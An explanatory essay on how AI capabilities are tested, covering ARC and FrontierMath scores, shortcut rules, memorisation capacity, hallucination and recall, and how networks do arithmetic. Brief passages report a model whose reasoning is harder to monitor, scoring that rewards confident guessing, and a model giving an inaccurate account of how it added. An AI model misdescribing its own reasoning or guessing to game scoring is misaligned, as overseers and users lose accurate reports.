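
| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 2 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 5 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 2 5 0 |
| Example 2 | 0 3 0 / 0 4 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 3 0 / 0 4 0 |
| Test | 6 0 0 / 0 0 7 / 6 0 0 | ? |

The numbers seem to fall until the floor or another number stops them. Example 1 alone might suggest that every number moves to the bottom row, but in example 2 the 3 stops one row higher, on top of the 4. In the test grid, the lower 6 is already on the floor, the upper 6 lands on it and the 7 falls one row, so the answer is 0 0 0 / 6 0 0 / 6 0 7.

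ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the format but has more complex rules. A harder version of this puzzle might clear any full row once everything has landed, so the solver would have to find two rules and the order in which they apply.

Two people tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, recruited members of the public with no training and kept only the puzzles that at least two of them had solved independently. IntuitionLabs' *GPT-5.2 & ARC-AGI-2* (2026) gives the average time as about 2.3 minutes a puzzle. The claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 means that at least two people solved each puzzle. Up to ten people tried each one, so a puzzle that eight of them failed would still be kept, and a typical individual scores below 100%.

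Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low for years. GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, but that December a preview of OpenAI's o3, an early model trained to write long chains of thought, reached 75.7%. On ARC-AGI-2, the best systems scored below 10% in March 2025. By that December, ARC Prize (2025) listed Claude Opus 4.5, from the AI company Anthropic, at 37.6%. The leaderboard in ARC Prize's *Results* shows GPT-5.6 reaching 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 reaching 95.8% in November.

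GPT-6.2 also scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the same as several of its competitors. The benchmark is therefore saturated, meaning that the best systems score too high for it to distinguish between them, though it still distinguishes between weaker ones. Inkling 2 Mini, a small model that Thinking Machines released in the same week as GPT-6.2, scored 84.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 49.3% on ARC-AGI-2.

### Guessing, checking and revising

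Much of the progress in 2025 came from the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it and uses the errors to improve it. ARC puzzles suit this method because each example comes with its correct output. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a loop that the company Poetiq built around existing models. A model writes a program to solve the puzzle, and the software runs it and checks the result. The system then fixes any errors and combines several independent runs.

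In the falling-numbers puzzle, a first program might move every number to the bottom row. It would reproduce example 1 but fail on example 2, where the 3 and the 4 would land in the same cell. Given that mismatch, the model might write a second program that stacks each number on top of the one below it. This one reproduces both examples, so the system can run it on the test grid.

Chollet and colleagues verified that Poetiq's loop raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. The cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. Reasoning models do something similar in their chain of thought, testing an idea against the examples and dropping it if it fails. Longer reasoning is not always necessary. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro wrote 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, wrote 138,000.

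How well a loop works depends on how well its results are checked. Chollet and colleagues concluded that AI could reliably automate a task if the model had enough knowledge of the field and something could verify the result. They added that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in this way, which seems too strong, since nobody solves a problem in number theory without knowing some number theory. The need for verification also matters outside the test. For example, a manager choosing between two job applicants has no worked examples with correct answers to try a decision on.

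A narrow system can also score well on ARC. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a large language model's, and learned from puzzles without first training on text. It cannot read a sentence and is as narrow as Deep Blue, yet it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, far above GPT-4o.

### Practice on similar puzzles

Sceptics say high scores reflect training on similar puzzles. The puzzles that count towards official scores are not public, but 400 training puzzles are, and developers can generate many more. Chollet and colleagues found a sign of this when they tested Gemini 3 Deep Think. Its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model must have learned the colour code in training. The researchers believe this familiarity helps models solve the puzzles,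 but they could not measure how much or tell whether developers had intended it.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and a co-author, starts each puzzle as an untrained network with 76,000 parameters and learns only from that puzzle's own grids. It solves about 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles this way, so practice on other puzzles cannot fully explain success on the test. But a model that has had a lot of practice can still do badly when the format changes. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on the interactive ARC-AGI-3, a gap that GPT-6 closed within two months. Early results on a new kind of test deserve the most weight, because developers have had less time to prepare for it.

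### Known answers and open problems

Mathematics offers harder problems than coloured grids, including some that nobody has solved. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, is a set of original problems by expert mathematicians. Nearly all the problems are private, and the hardest can take a specialist days to solve. A model being tested can run Python code, and it submits an answer, often a whole number or a formula, that a program can check.

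On Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, the best score at launch in July 2025 was about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* recorded 13% for GPT-5 Pro later that year, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems, or 97.6%.

Some of that rise may come from corrections to the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 corrected 12 of the tier's 50 problems and removed seven. A model that solves a problem correctly loses the point if the answer key is wrong, so scores from before the update may be too low and are not strictly comparable with later ones.

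OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see part of it, which again raises the question of whether its models have practised on the problems. Epoch AI withheld 20 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems from the company. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the withheld problems and 25% of the ones OpenAI could see. If access had inflated the score, the model should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see. However, the difference was not statistically significant, and the result doesn't show whether access affected the scores of later models.

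Nobody can train a model on the answer to a problem that has none. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, built a test from 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them from the 652 unsolved problems on the Erdős website, and included only those whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The model has one attempt at each, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time and no internet access. It must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. The other models solved none, though they had done well on Tier 4:

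| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 68 open problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 2 solved (3%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 0 solved |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 0 solved |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 0 solved |

One of the 68 problems concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that, for *n* numbers, the largest can never be less than some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest can be as small a fraction of 2^n as one likes. The benchmark score excludes this result because the attempt cost $405, which was over the budget. When Adamczewski and Bloom allowed bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the 68, including this one, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

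The gap between 97.6% and 3% has several causes. People have already solved every FrontierMath problem, so existing methods are enough, and the model needs to give only the final answer. An open problem may need a new idea, and it also needs a full Lean proof, which can be far longer than an ordinary one. In an example from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an OpenAI model's proof for another Erdős problem, on distances between points, ran to 18 pages, and the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. The 3% may therefore understate Astra's mathematical ability. A high FrontierMath score is good evidence that a model can carry out long, expert reasoning towards a known answer, while the open problems test how often it can find something new within a fixed budget.

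The First Proof project avoids the Lean problem by using research questions that mathematicians had already solved but never published. Referees grade the written proofs much as they would for a journal. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round, for seven of the ten problems, at least one of four AI systems produced a proof that received a passing grade. Scientific American described the models as useful but "deeply flawed" research assistants.

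According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from an OpenAI release that month, which contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI told reporters that nearly every paper had come from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised people to treat that claim as unverified until others could use the model. His doubt is about how much help the model had and doesn't apply to proofs that Lean has checked.

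Announcements like this are still weak evidence of how reliable a model is. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, pointed out that "successes are announced and failures are not." Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician and Claude found in November 2026 shows that AI can help solve a problem that hard, but not how often it would succeed. Using open problems doesn't completely rule out leaks either. After OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, an academic suggested that the model might have drawn on his unpublished work, which the company denies, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

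### Reaching the answer by another route

A model could solve the falling-numbers puzzle by sorting each column so that the smallest number is at the top. Since 0 stands for an empty cell, this gives the right output for both examples and the test grid. It fails for a column with a 4 above a 3, because the numbers should keep their order as they fall and sorting would swap them. Someone looking at colours would not think of this rule, since green is not smaller than yellow, but a model that reads digits might.

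In a 2025 study, Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues found that shortcuts like this were common. They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the same format, and collected each model's rule as well as its answer. Some models were as accurate as people, but their rules expressed the designer's intended idea much less often than people's rules did. Newer models may do better.

Song, Han and Goodman (2026) say it is still controversial whether language models reason in a human-like way. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* surveys cases in which models fail, without trying to settle that question. It covers models up to about o3-mini, which OpenAI released in early 2025, so its list of failures is best used as a set of checks to run on newer systems.

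Finding a rule from a few examples was one of the weaknesses they identified, and the ARC scores show that the best models have largely overcome it on that kind of puzzle. Another was combining facts, as models that could answer two questions separately often failed on one that needed both answers. Given the Tier 4 scores, this is unlikely to be a general weakness of today's strongest models, at least when they can write out their steps.

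Other failures are harder to rule out. Small changes to a school mathematics problem, such as a new name or an irrelevant sentence, lowered many models' scores. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100% to 39% on fresh software flaws, which suggests that even a much stronger model can still do worse on unfamiliar items, though this was in a different field. Song and colleagues also discuss the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" cannot work out that B is A. GPT-4 could usually name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, often failed to name her son. ARC puzzles cannot detect this because they put everything the model needs into the context window. Models also struggle with counting, partly because they read tokens rather than individual letters.

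Planning tests can instead understate a model's ability. A 2025 study that the survey covers gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, and found that accuracy collapsed as the stack grew. With ten discs, the shortest solution has 1,023 moves. A critic replied that the models had run out of room to write the moves down, and that some instances of another puzzle in the study had no solution. If the critic is right, a model could know how to solve the Tower of Hanoi and still fail the test.

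Changing the problem reveals more about how a model reasons than reading its chain of thought, which does not settle the question. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, partly because Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps. Someone who has understood the falling numbers will still solve the puzzle if the digits 3 and 4 trade places throughout, or if the whole puzzle is turned on its side so that everything falls to the right. The sorting rule fails when the digits trade places, because example 2 then has the larger number on top. If a system keeps its score through changes like these, its rule works in general, and for most practical purposes it matters little whether a person would have used the same one.

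## Testing recall

The perfect recall in the popular description requires a system to match an ordinary file, which returns a saved phone number digit for digit. A system built around a language model can keep that number in four places: the model's parameters, its context window, an external file or database, and parameters that developers change through further training. A demonstration rarely shows which of the four the system used. A chatbot that gives a museum's correct opening hours may have learned them in training, read them on a web page a second earlier, or found them in its notes from last week.

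A tester has to control where a model's answers can come from. To test closed-book recall, or answering from the model's parameters alone, the tester switches off search, files and saved notes and starts a new conversation for each question.

### How much the parameters can hold

Nobody chooses which facts a network retains in its parameters during training. A question retrieves a fact when its tokens steer the network's calculation towards the tokens of the answer, so recall depends partly on the wording. It can also depend on the direction of the question, as when a model could name Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name him when asked who her son was.

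Measuring how much a model has memorised is hard because a correct answer need not come from memory. A model that prints the 31 digits of 2^100 may have memorised them or calculated them. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *How much do language models memorize?* by training models on random data, which has no pattern to learn.

The researchers drew the 64 tokens in each training sequence at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Specifying one choice out of 2,048 takes 11 bits, so a sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. After training, they looked at the probability the model gave to each correct token. A probability of 1/2,048 is no better than chance and means the model has stored nothing about that token, while a probability close to 1 means it has stored all 11 bits. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 1/2, one bit per token would be missing,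 so it would have stored 640 of the 704 bits. The researchers added up the stored bits over the whole training set.

They then repeated the training with larger and larger sets. The models memorised the small sets completely, but past a certain size the total amount memorised stopped rising. One model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, the content of some 36,000 sequences. That is 3.65 bits per parameter, close to the researchers' overall estimate of about 3.6. They stored most models' parameters as 16-bit numbers, and switching to 32-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the digits in a parameter evidently don't add to storage.

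Other measurements are lower. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies and measured about 2 bits per parameter. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* that this figure came from showing the models each fact 1,000 times, and that it fell to 1 bit with 100 showings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which applied Morris's method to another family of small models, gives about 0.78 bits per parameter.

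Basareh and colleagues looked for the smallest model that could memorise a set of facts without error. Each fact had the form "Paris, capital of, France", except that they chose the last item at random, and the models could see it up to 40,000 times. They found that a model's width, or how many numbers it uses to represent each token, needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of facts. Each doubling of a large set of facts adds about the same small amount of width. They suggest that language models may therefore hold substantially more facts than earlier studies estimated.

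Their own figures support a narrower conclusion. The largest test had 49,920 facts, and each answer was one of 16,640 names, which takes about 14 bits to specify, for a total of about 700,000 bits. The part of the network that does the processing had only 4,617 parameters, but the model also needed a table with a row of numbers for every name, which had about 316,000 parameters. Counting both gives about 2.2 bits per parameter. The ratio stayed between 2.04 and 2.19 for the six largest sets, so it had more or less stopped growing.

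The estimates range from under 1 bit to nearly 4, depending on what the models memorise, how often it appears in training and how carefully the researchers tune that training. All come from models far smaller than commercial ones, so applying them to a large model is an extrapolation.

Even at the highest estimate, 3.6 bits per parameter, a large model could store only a small fraction of its training text. A trillion parameters would hold 450 gigabytes at that rate, or 250 gigabytes at 2 bits each. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model trained on 15 trillion tokens, and put that text at about 7 terabytes. That is probably the compressed size, because a token usually stands for about four characters, which would make the plain text nearer 60 terabytes. For a trillion-parameter model trained on the same text, 450 gigabytes would be about 6% of the compressed version and less than 1%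 of the plain one. The parameters also have to hold grammar, reasoning skills and everything else the model can do.

A model of this size cannot keep most of its training text word for word. When Morris and colleagues trained models on web text, the models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity. They then began to learn patterns shared by many passages, and their predictions of new text improved. After training on a large set of text with duplicates removed, the models completed passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen. But a model may well recite a famous speech perfectly because the text appears thousands of times online, so reciting one is a poor test of recall.

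### Rare facts

Capacity limits how many facts a model can store, but a fact also has to appear often enough in training for the model to recall it. Li (2026) tested this in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* with 1,400 questions in seven groups, from well known to very obscure. Typical questions ask for the year an institution was founded, or for a computer scientist's field and one piece of that person's work. Li chose facts that a model cannot work out. If an institution could plausibly have been founded in any of 500 years, storing the exact year takes about 9 bits, and better reasoning cannot reduce that.

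Li put the questions to 201 models. Among the 93 open models used to fit the trend, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Release date made no measurable difference once Li allowed for size. In reasoning, by contrast, a small new model often matches a large old one. Chains of thought added 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs of models, with the biggest gains on questions of medium difficulty and none on the most obscure. It seems that writing out steps can help a model recall a fact it has stored, but can't supply a missing one.

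The best overall scores were 83.4% for GPT-5.5 Pro and 80.5% for Claude Fable 5. On the most obscure group of questions, leading models scored about 22% to 28%, and Li thinks lucky guesses account for part of that. That group contains only questions that one leading model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had failed, so the scores are not an estimate of how many rare facts models know in general. They are still far from perfect recall, which an ordinary database containing the 1,400 answers would achieve.

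Li's scoring also gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so the scores don't separate cautious models from ignorant ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, well below the older Opus 4.6, and Li attributes the fall mostly to more frequent refusals to answer.

### Why models state false facts with confidence

When asked about a person it has no information on, a language model often returns something that looks like a record, where a database would return nothing. This error is usually called a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

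Their explanation begins with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to produce text like the text it has read. Spelling follows patterns, so a model that has seen enough text rarely misspells a word, but birthdays follow no pattern. A model that has learned what sentences about birthdays look like, but not a particular person's birthday, gives some probability to all 365 dates, only one of which is right.

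Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing generating true statements with labelling statements as true or false, when half are true and half are plausible errors. They prove that the error rate in generating is at least about twice the error rate in labelling. If a model labels birthdays no better than a coin toss, it mislabels half, and nearly all the birthdays it generates will be wrong.

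They also give a way to estimate how common such errors will be. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been through this first stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Similar reasoning applies to birdwatching. If 20 of the first 100 birds belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. In the same way, a large share of facts seen once is a sign that many others never appeared. The result holds even if the training text contains no mistakes.

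A model could avoid these errors by declining to answer, and later training can teach it to. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a 25% chance of being right expects a quarter of a point from guessing and nothing from leaving a blank. If wrong answers lost a point, the same guess would lose half a point on average, and guessing would beat leaving a blank only when the chance of being right was above 50%. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a related problem in the later stages of training, where scoring that favours long and confident answers teaches models to produce them whether or not they are correct.

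This account explains why hallucinations persist without implying that they are inevitable. It also makes the testable prediction that models should improve when developers care about a test that penalizes wrong answers.

### Closed-book scores in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is one such test, with difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts one and a refusal leaves the score unchanged, so the net score runs from −100 to 100. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%.

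The test's hallucination rate is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right, not among all questions. From the published scores one can work out roughly what happened to every 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 36 | 11% |

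Fable 5.1 recalled more facts than Carbon, but when it failed it usually gave a false answer, whereas Carbon more often declined to answer. A lawyer checking citations would probably prefer Carbon, while someone who verifies every answer anyway might prefer Fable. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score was not among the top three, so it cannot have answered more than about half the questions correctly.

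Developers can shift this balance. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined closed-book questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, with a slightly lower net result. But Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate on an earlier version of its Omniscience test fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

OpenAI itself reported a hallucination rate of 2% for Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found that the launch post first gave 4.2%, and that the same revision lowered Sol's rate from 12.2% to 9.4%. Rates of 51% and 2% for one model do not necessarily conflict, since the questions and the calculation may both differ. A hallucination rate is hard to interpret unless the developer explains what it is a percentage of.

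Scores on the Omniscience test have risen quickly. When it launched, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025), meaning their correct answers barely outnumbered their wrong ones. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so the rise to 54 probably understates the improvement. Models do about equally well on the public and private questions, so training on the public ones is unlikely to explain the scores. Still, the most accurate model failed to answer about a third of the questions correctly.

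### The context window

Information enters the context window when someone types it, attaches a document or lets the system fetch a page, and the text stays there unchanged. The network uses it through attention, a calculation that compares the current position with every earlier token, weights each token by relevance and combines their information accordingly. If a contract contains one phone number, the model will almost certainly copy the right digits, but if it contains forty similar numbers, the model may copy the wrong one. The information disappears when the conversation ends, or when the window fills up and the harness deletes or summarises the oldest part.

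In the basic test of this kind of recall, the tester hides a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. The tester repeats this with different text lengths and sentence positions to produce a grid of scores. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro found such sentences more than 99% of the time in texts of up to a million tokens. However, the question usually shares words with the hidden sentence, so the model only has to match them.

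NoLiMa, a 2025 test by Ali Modarressi and colleagues, removes the shared words. The hidden sentence might be that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To find the sentence, the model has to connect the opera house with the city. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of the length it could accept. The answer's position can matter too. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a set of documents, one of which contained the answer, and found that accuracy fell when that document was in the middle. In the worst positions, GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than with no documents.

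Much stronger models have replaced all of these, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the test designs are still useful. Newer tests require more than finding a sentence. In AA-LCR, which Artificial Analysis also runs, the model must combine information from different parts of documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Another Artificial Analysis test uses long, fragmented medical records. A low score on either could come from poor recall or poor reasoning. To tell which, a tester can ask the same questions again with only the relevant passages in the context window. If the score rises, the length of the text was the problem.

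Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If a model copies each figure from a document with 99% reliability and its errors are independent, the chance that it copies all 100 figures needed for a report correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A spreadsheet linked to the original file would reproduce all 100 correctly.

### Files, databases and search

The system gets a computer's exact memory only from an external store. If it looks up a record by an exact key, such as a customer number, the same digits come back every time.

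Most documents have no key to look them up by, so many systems search by meaning. The software cuts the documents into passages and uses a neural network to turn each one into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for passages that have similar meanings. It does the same with the question, finds the passages with the closest lists and copies them into the context window. This is known as retrieval-augmented generation. Although the stored text is exact, the search is approximate, so a question about this year's refund policy may bring back last year's, which is worded almost identically.

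The model then has to use what it has found. Suppose a system decides to search in 95% of the cases where it should, the search finds the right passage 90% of the time, and the model copies the fact correctly 98% of the time. All three steps succeed in about 84% of cases, even if the database contains no errors. A tester who sees only the final answer cannot tell which step failed, so testers should also check the search log.

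Search still helps most with facts that models recall poorly. Li cites Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023), who found that models were unreliable on less popular facts from memory and that retrieval succeeded where memory failed. But search does not remove hallucination. Kalai and colleagues note that their analysis also covers models that search, because a model can still guess if the search returns nothing useful. Two checks are worth adding to any test of retrieval. The first is to ask a question that the documents do not answer and see whether the system reports that the answer is missing. The second is to change a well-known fact in a test document, such as the city where a company has its headquarters, and see whether the answer follows the document or the model's training.

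Some workplace tests now check recall from documents directly. In the current version of a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with the company Harvey, graders compare each piece of work with its source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

### Memory between conversations

When a chatbot remembers a user's name from last month, the harness has usually saved a note or the old conversation and put some of it back into the context window. A product can therefore seem to have long-term memory even though Hendrycks and colleagues gave the underlying models zero for storing new information. What the harness keeps can greatly affect results, as preserved reasoning did for Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

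Memory of this kind can fail when the system writes a note or when it reads one. A summary may leave out a detail that matters later, and a search may miss a note that uses different words. Two notes may also conflict. If a user says in March that they live in Leeds and in June that they have moved to Lisbon, both notes are accurate records, but the system has to work out that only the second still applies.

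LongMemEval, which Di Wu and colleagues published in 2024, tests for such problems with 500 questions about long chat histories. Some ask for a single detail, and others need facts from several conversations, the order of events, or the latest version of something that changed. A few can't be answered from the history. Commercial assistants and models with long context windows lost about 30% of their accuracy when they had to remember information across many conversations. Developers of memory software have since reported much higher scores. Because the chat histories are public, a buyer would learn more from a trial of several weeks with their own staff.

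A note to use the new invoice template will fix the next invoice if the system retrieves it. A trainee who has made 200 invoices also learns to notice unusual ones, but the system will not learn this from the note alone. The tester should check for that kind of learning separately, by measuring whether performance on new cases improves with practice.

### Training the model further

The remaining way to store something new is to change the model's parameters by training it on new text after the main training. This can make the model forget what it learned earlier. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on addition problems involving the number 1, then on problems involving the number 2. As it learned the second set, it lost the first. The same parameters hold both sets, and nothing in the later training protects the earlier answers. Developers can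 reduce the forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training, but they have to keep those examples and pay to train on them again.

Forgetting also affects large models. Li cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models retained fewer facts as they went through successive stages of further training. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, who found that training a model on new information can at first lower its hallucination rate and later raise it.

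Another approach is to leave the original parameters alone and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. This protects the old knowledge better, but the adapter has limited capacity. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) applies the random-data method to a common type of adapter. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adapter stored 2 bits per adapter parameter, and possibly could have stored more. On several smaller models, measured memorisation was zero with the largest training set. The adapter had learned what random text generally looks like, but had not measurably memorised any one sequence within the training time. At 2 bits per parameter, an adapter with 10 million parameters would hold about 2.5 megabytes, less than one photo from many phones.

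Competition for space shows up clearly in very small models. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained a network with about 6,000 parameters on 50 capital cities, and it recalled them all. When they trained a network of the same design on both the capitals and simple arithmetic, it recalled 88% of the capitals. Commercial models have far more room, so this result only illustrates the mechanism.

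Further training can store some information durably. Li mentions researchers who trained a single system on 24,576 "fingerprints", secret prompts with fixed replies that identify a model, and the fingerprints survived later training. But adding selected strings once is much easier than learning from every working day without losing anything. Developers also have a reason to keep a released model's parameters fixed, because many customers share them. A change that suits one customer, or stores that customer's private data, would affect everyone.

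### A checklist for recall

Each of these tests isolates a different failure:

| Test | Store | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about obscure facts with all tools off | Parameters | The model never stored the fact, or stored it too weakly |
| Repeat a question, reword it and reverse it | Parameters | The answer changes, so it may be a guess |
| Ask about people or events that the tester invented | Parameters | The model makes up an answer |
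| Hide facts at several lengths and depths, without shared words | Context window | Recall gets worse with length or position |
| Ask for one of many similar numbers | Context window | The model copies the wrong one |
| Alter a known fact in a document | Files and search | The model skips the search or ignores the document |
| Give a correction, then check it a week later | Notes between conversations | The system lost the note or used an outdated one |
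| Repeat old tests after an update | Further training | The model has forgotten something |

Only a file or database gives exact recall by itself, and errors can still enter if the model retypes what it finds. For a bank account number or a drug dose, it is safer for ordinary software to copy the value from the database into the finished document. The model then only has to choose the right record, which a tester can check against the one a person would have chosen.

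## Testing calculation

The popular description of AGI includes a computer's exact arithmetic. A system built around a language model can answer a calculation directly, write out its working first, or pass the calculation to a program. These methods differ greatly in reliability, and a user who sees only the answer often cannot tell which one the system used. A tester should therefore try the system without written working, then with it, and then with its tools switched on.

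### How a network adds two numbers

A network receives a number as tokens. GPT-5 splits digits into groups of three from the left, so 317 is one token and a 100-digit number is 33 three-digit tokens followed by a one-digit token. Google's Gemma models use one token per digit. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, its representation, and passes it through dozens of layers of calculation. Nobody programs the method for addition, so researchers have to work it out from the network's internal numbers.

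Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with six to eight billion parameters. They gave each one all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 8B answered 98.0% correctly and GPT-J, an older model, 80.5%. Inside the models, a number has a position along a line and also a position on four dials, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. On a dial that repeats every T, the number a sits at the angle 2πa/T, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. To add two numbers, the network in effect turns each dial by both angles. Here is 36 + 59:

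| Dial repeats every | 36 is at | 59 is at | The sum is at | What this says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | It is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | It is close to 95 |

The last dial would be enough if the network read it perfectly, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 97. On the dial that repeats every 10 they are 36 degrees apart, which makes the last digit much easier to read. To test what would happen without the dials, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers. The fit was almost perfect, but adding positions along that line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

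To check that the model uses the dials, the researchers ran it on a sum and replaced its representation of the first number with the line and dial positions of a different number. This shifted the model towards the new answer about 86% as strongly as swapping in the different number's whole representation. They could not find the exact step at which the network combines the dials' angles.

GPT-J's mistakes fit this account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. The researchers found that the model's scores for possible answers rise and fall every 10, so 85 and 105 also score well when the answer is 95. Missed carries don't seem to explain the low answers, which were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more.

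Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe the process differently in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied individual neurons, the small units that make up each layer, in four models including Llama 3 8B. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. If another neuron raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, the two together would favour 158, 168 and 178, and further rules would pick out 158. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic, and 91% of these matched a rule that a person could recognise. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each of the four operations served only that operation, so the network has nothing like a processor's single arithmetic unit.

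The two accounts may be compatible, since a neuron that favours answers ending in 8 could be reading the dial that repeats every 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found weaker evidence for the dial method in Llama than in GPT-J, and suspect that Llama uses other methods as well. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found a similar mixture in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one path through the network estimated the size of the sum and another worked out from the 6 and the 9 that it ends in 5. Asked how it got 95, Claude described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as taught in school. A tester therefore learns little from asking a model how it did a sum.

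Llama 3.1 8B uses the same mechanism for other tasks. According to Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, it finds the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February.

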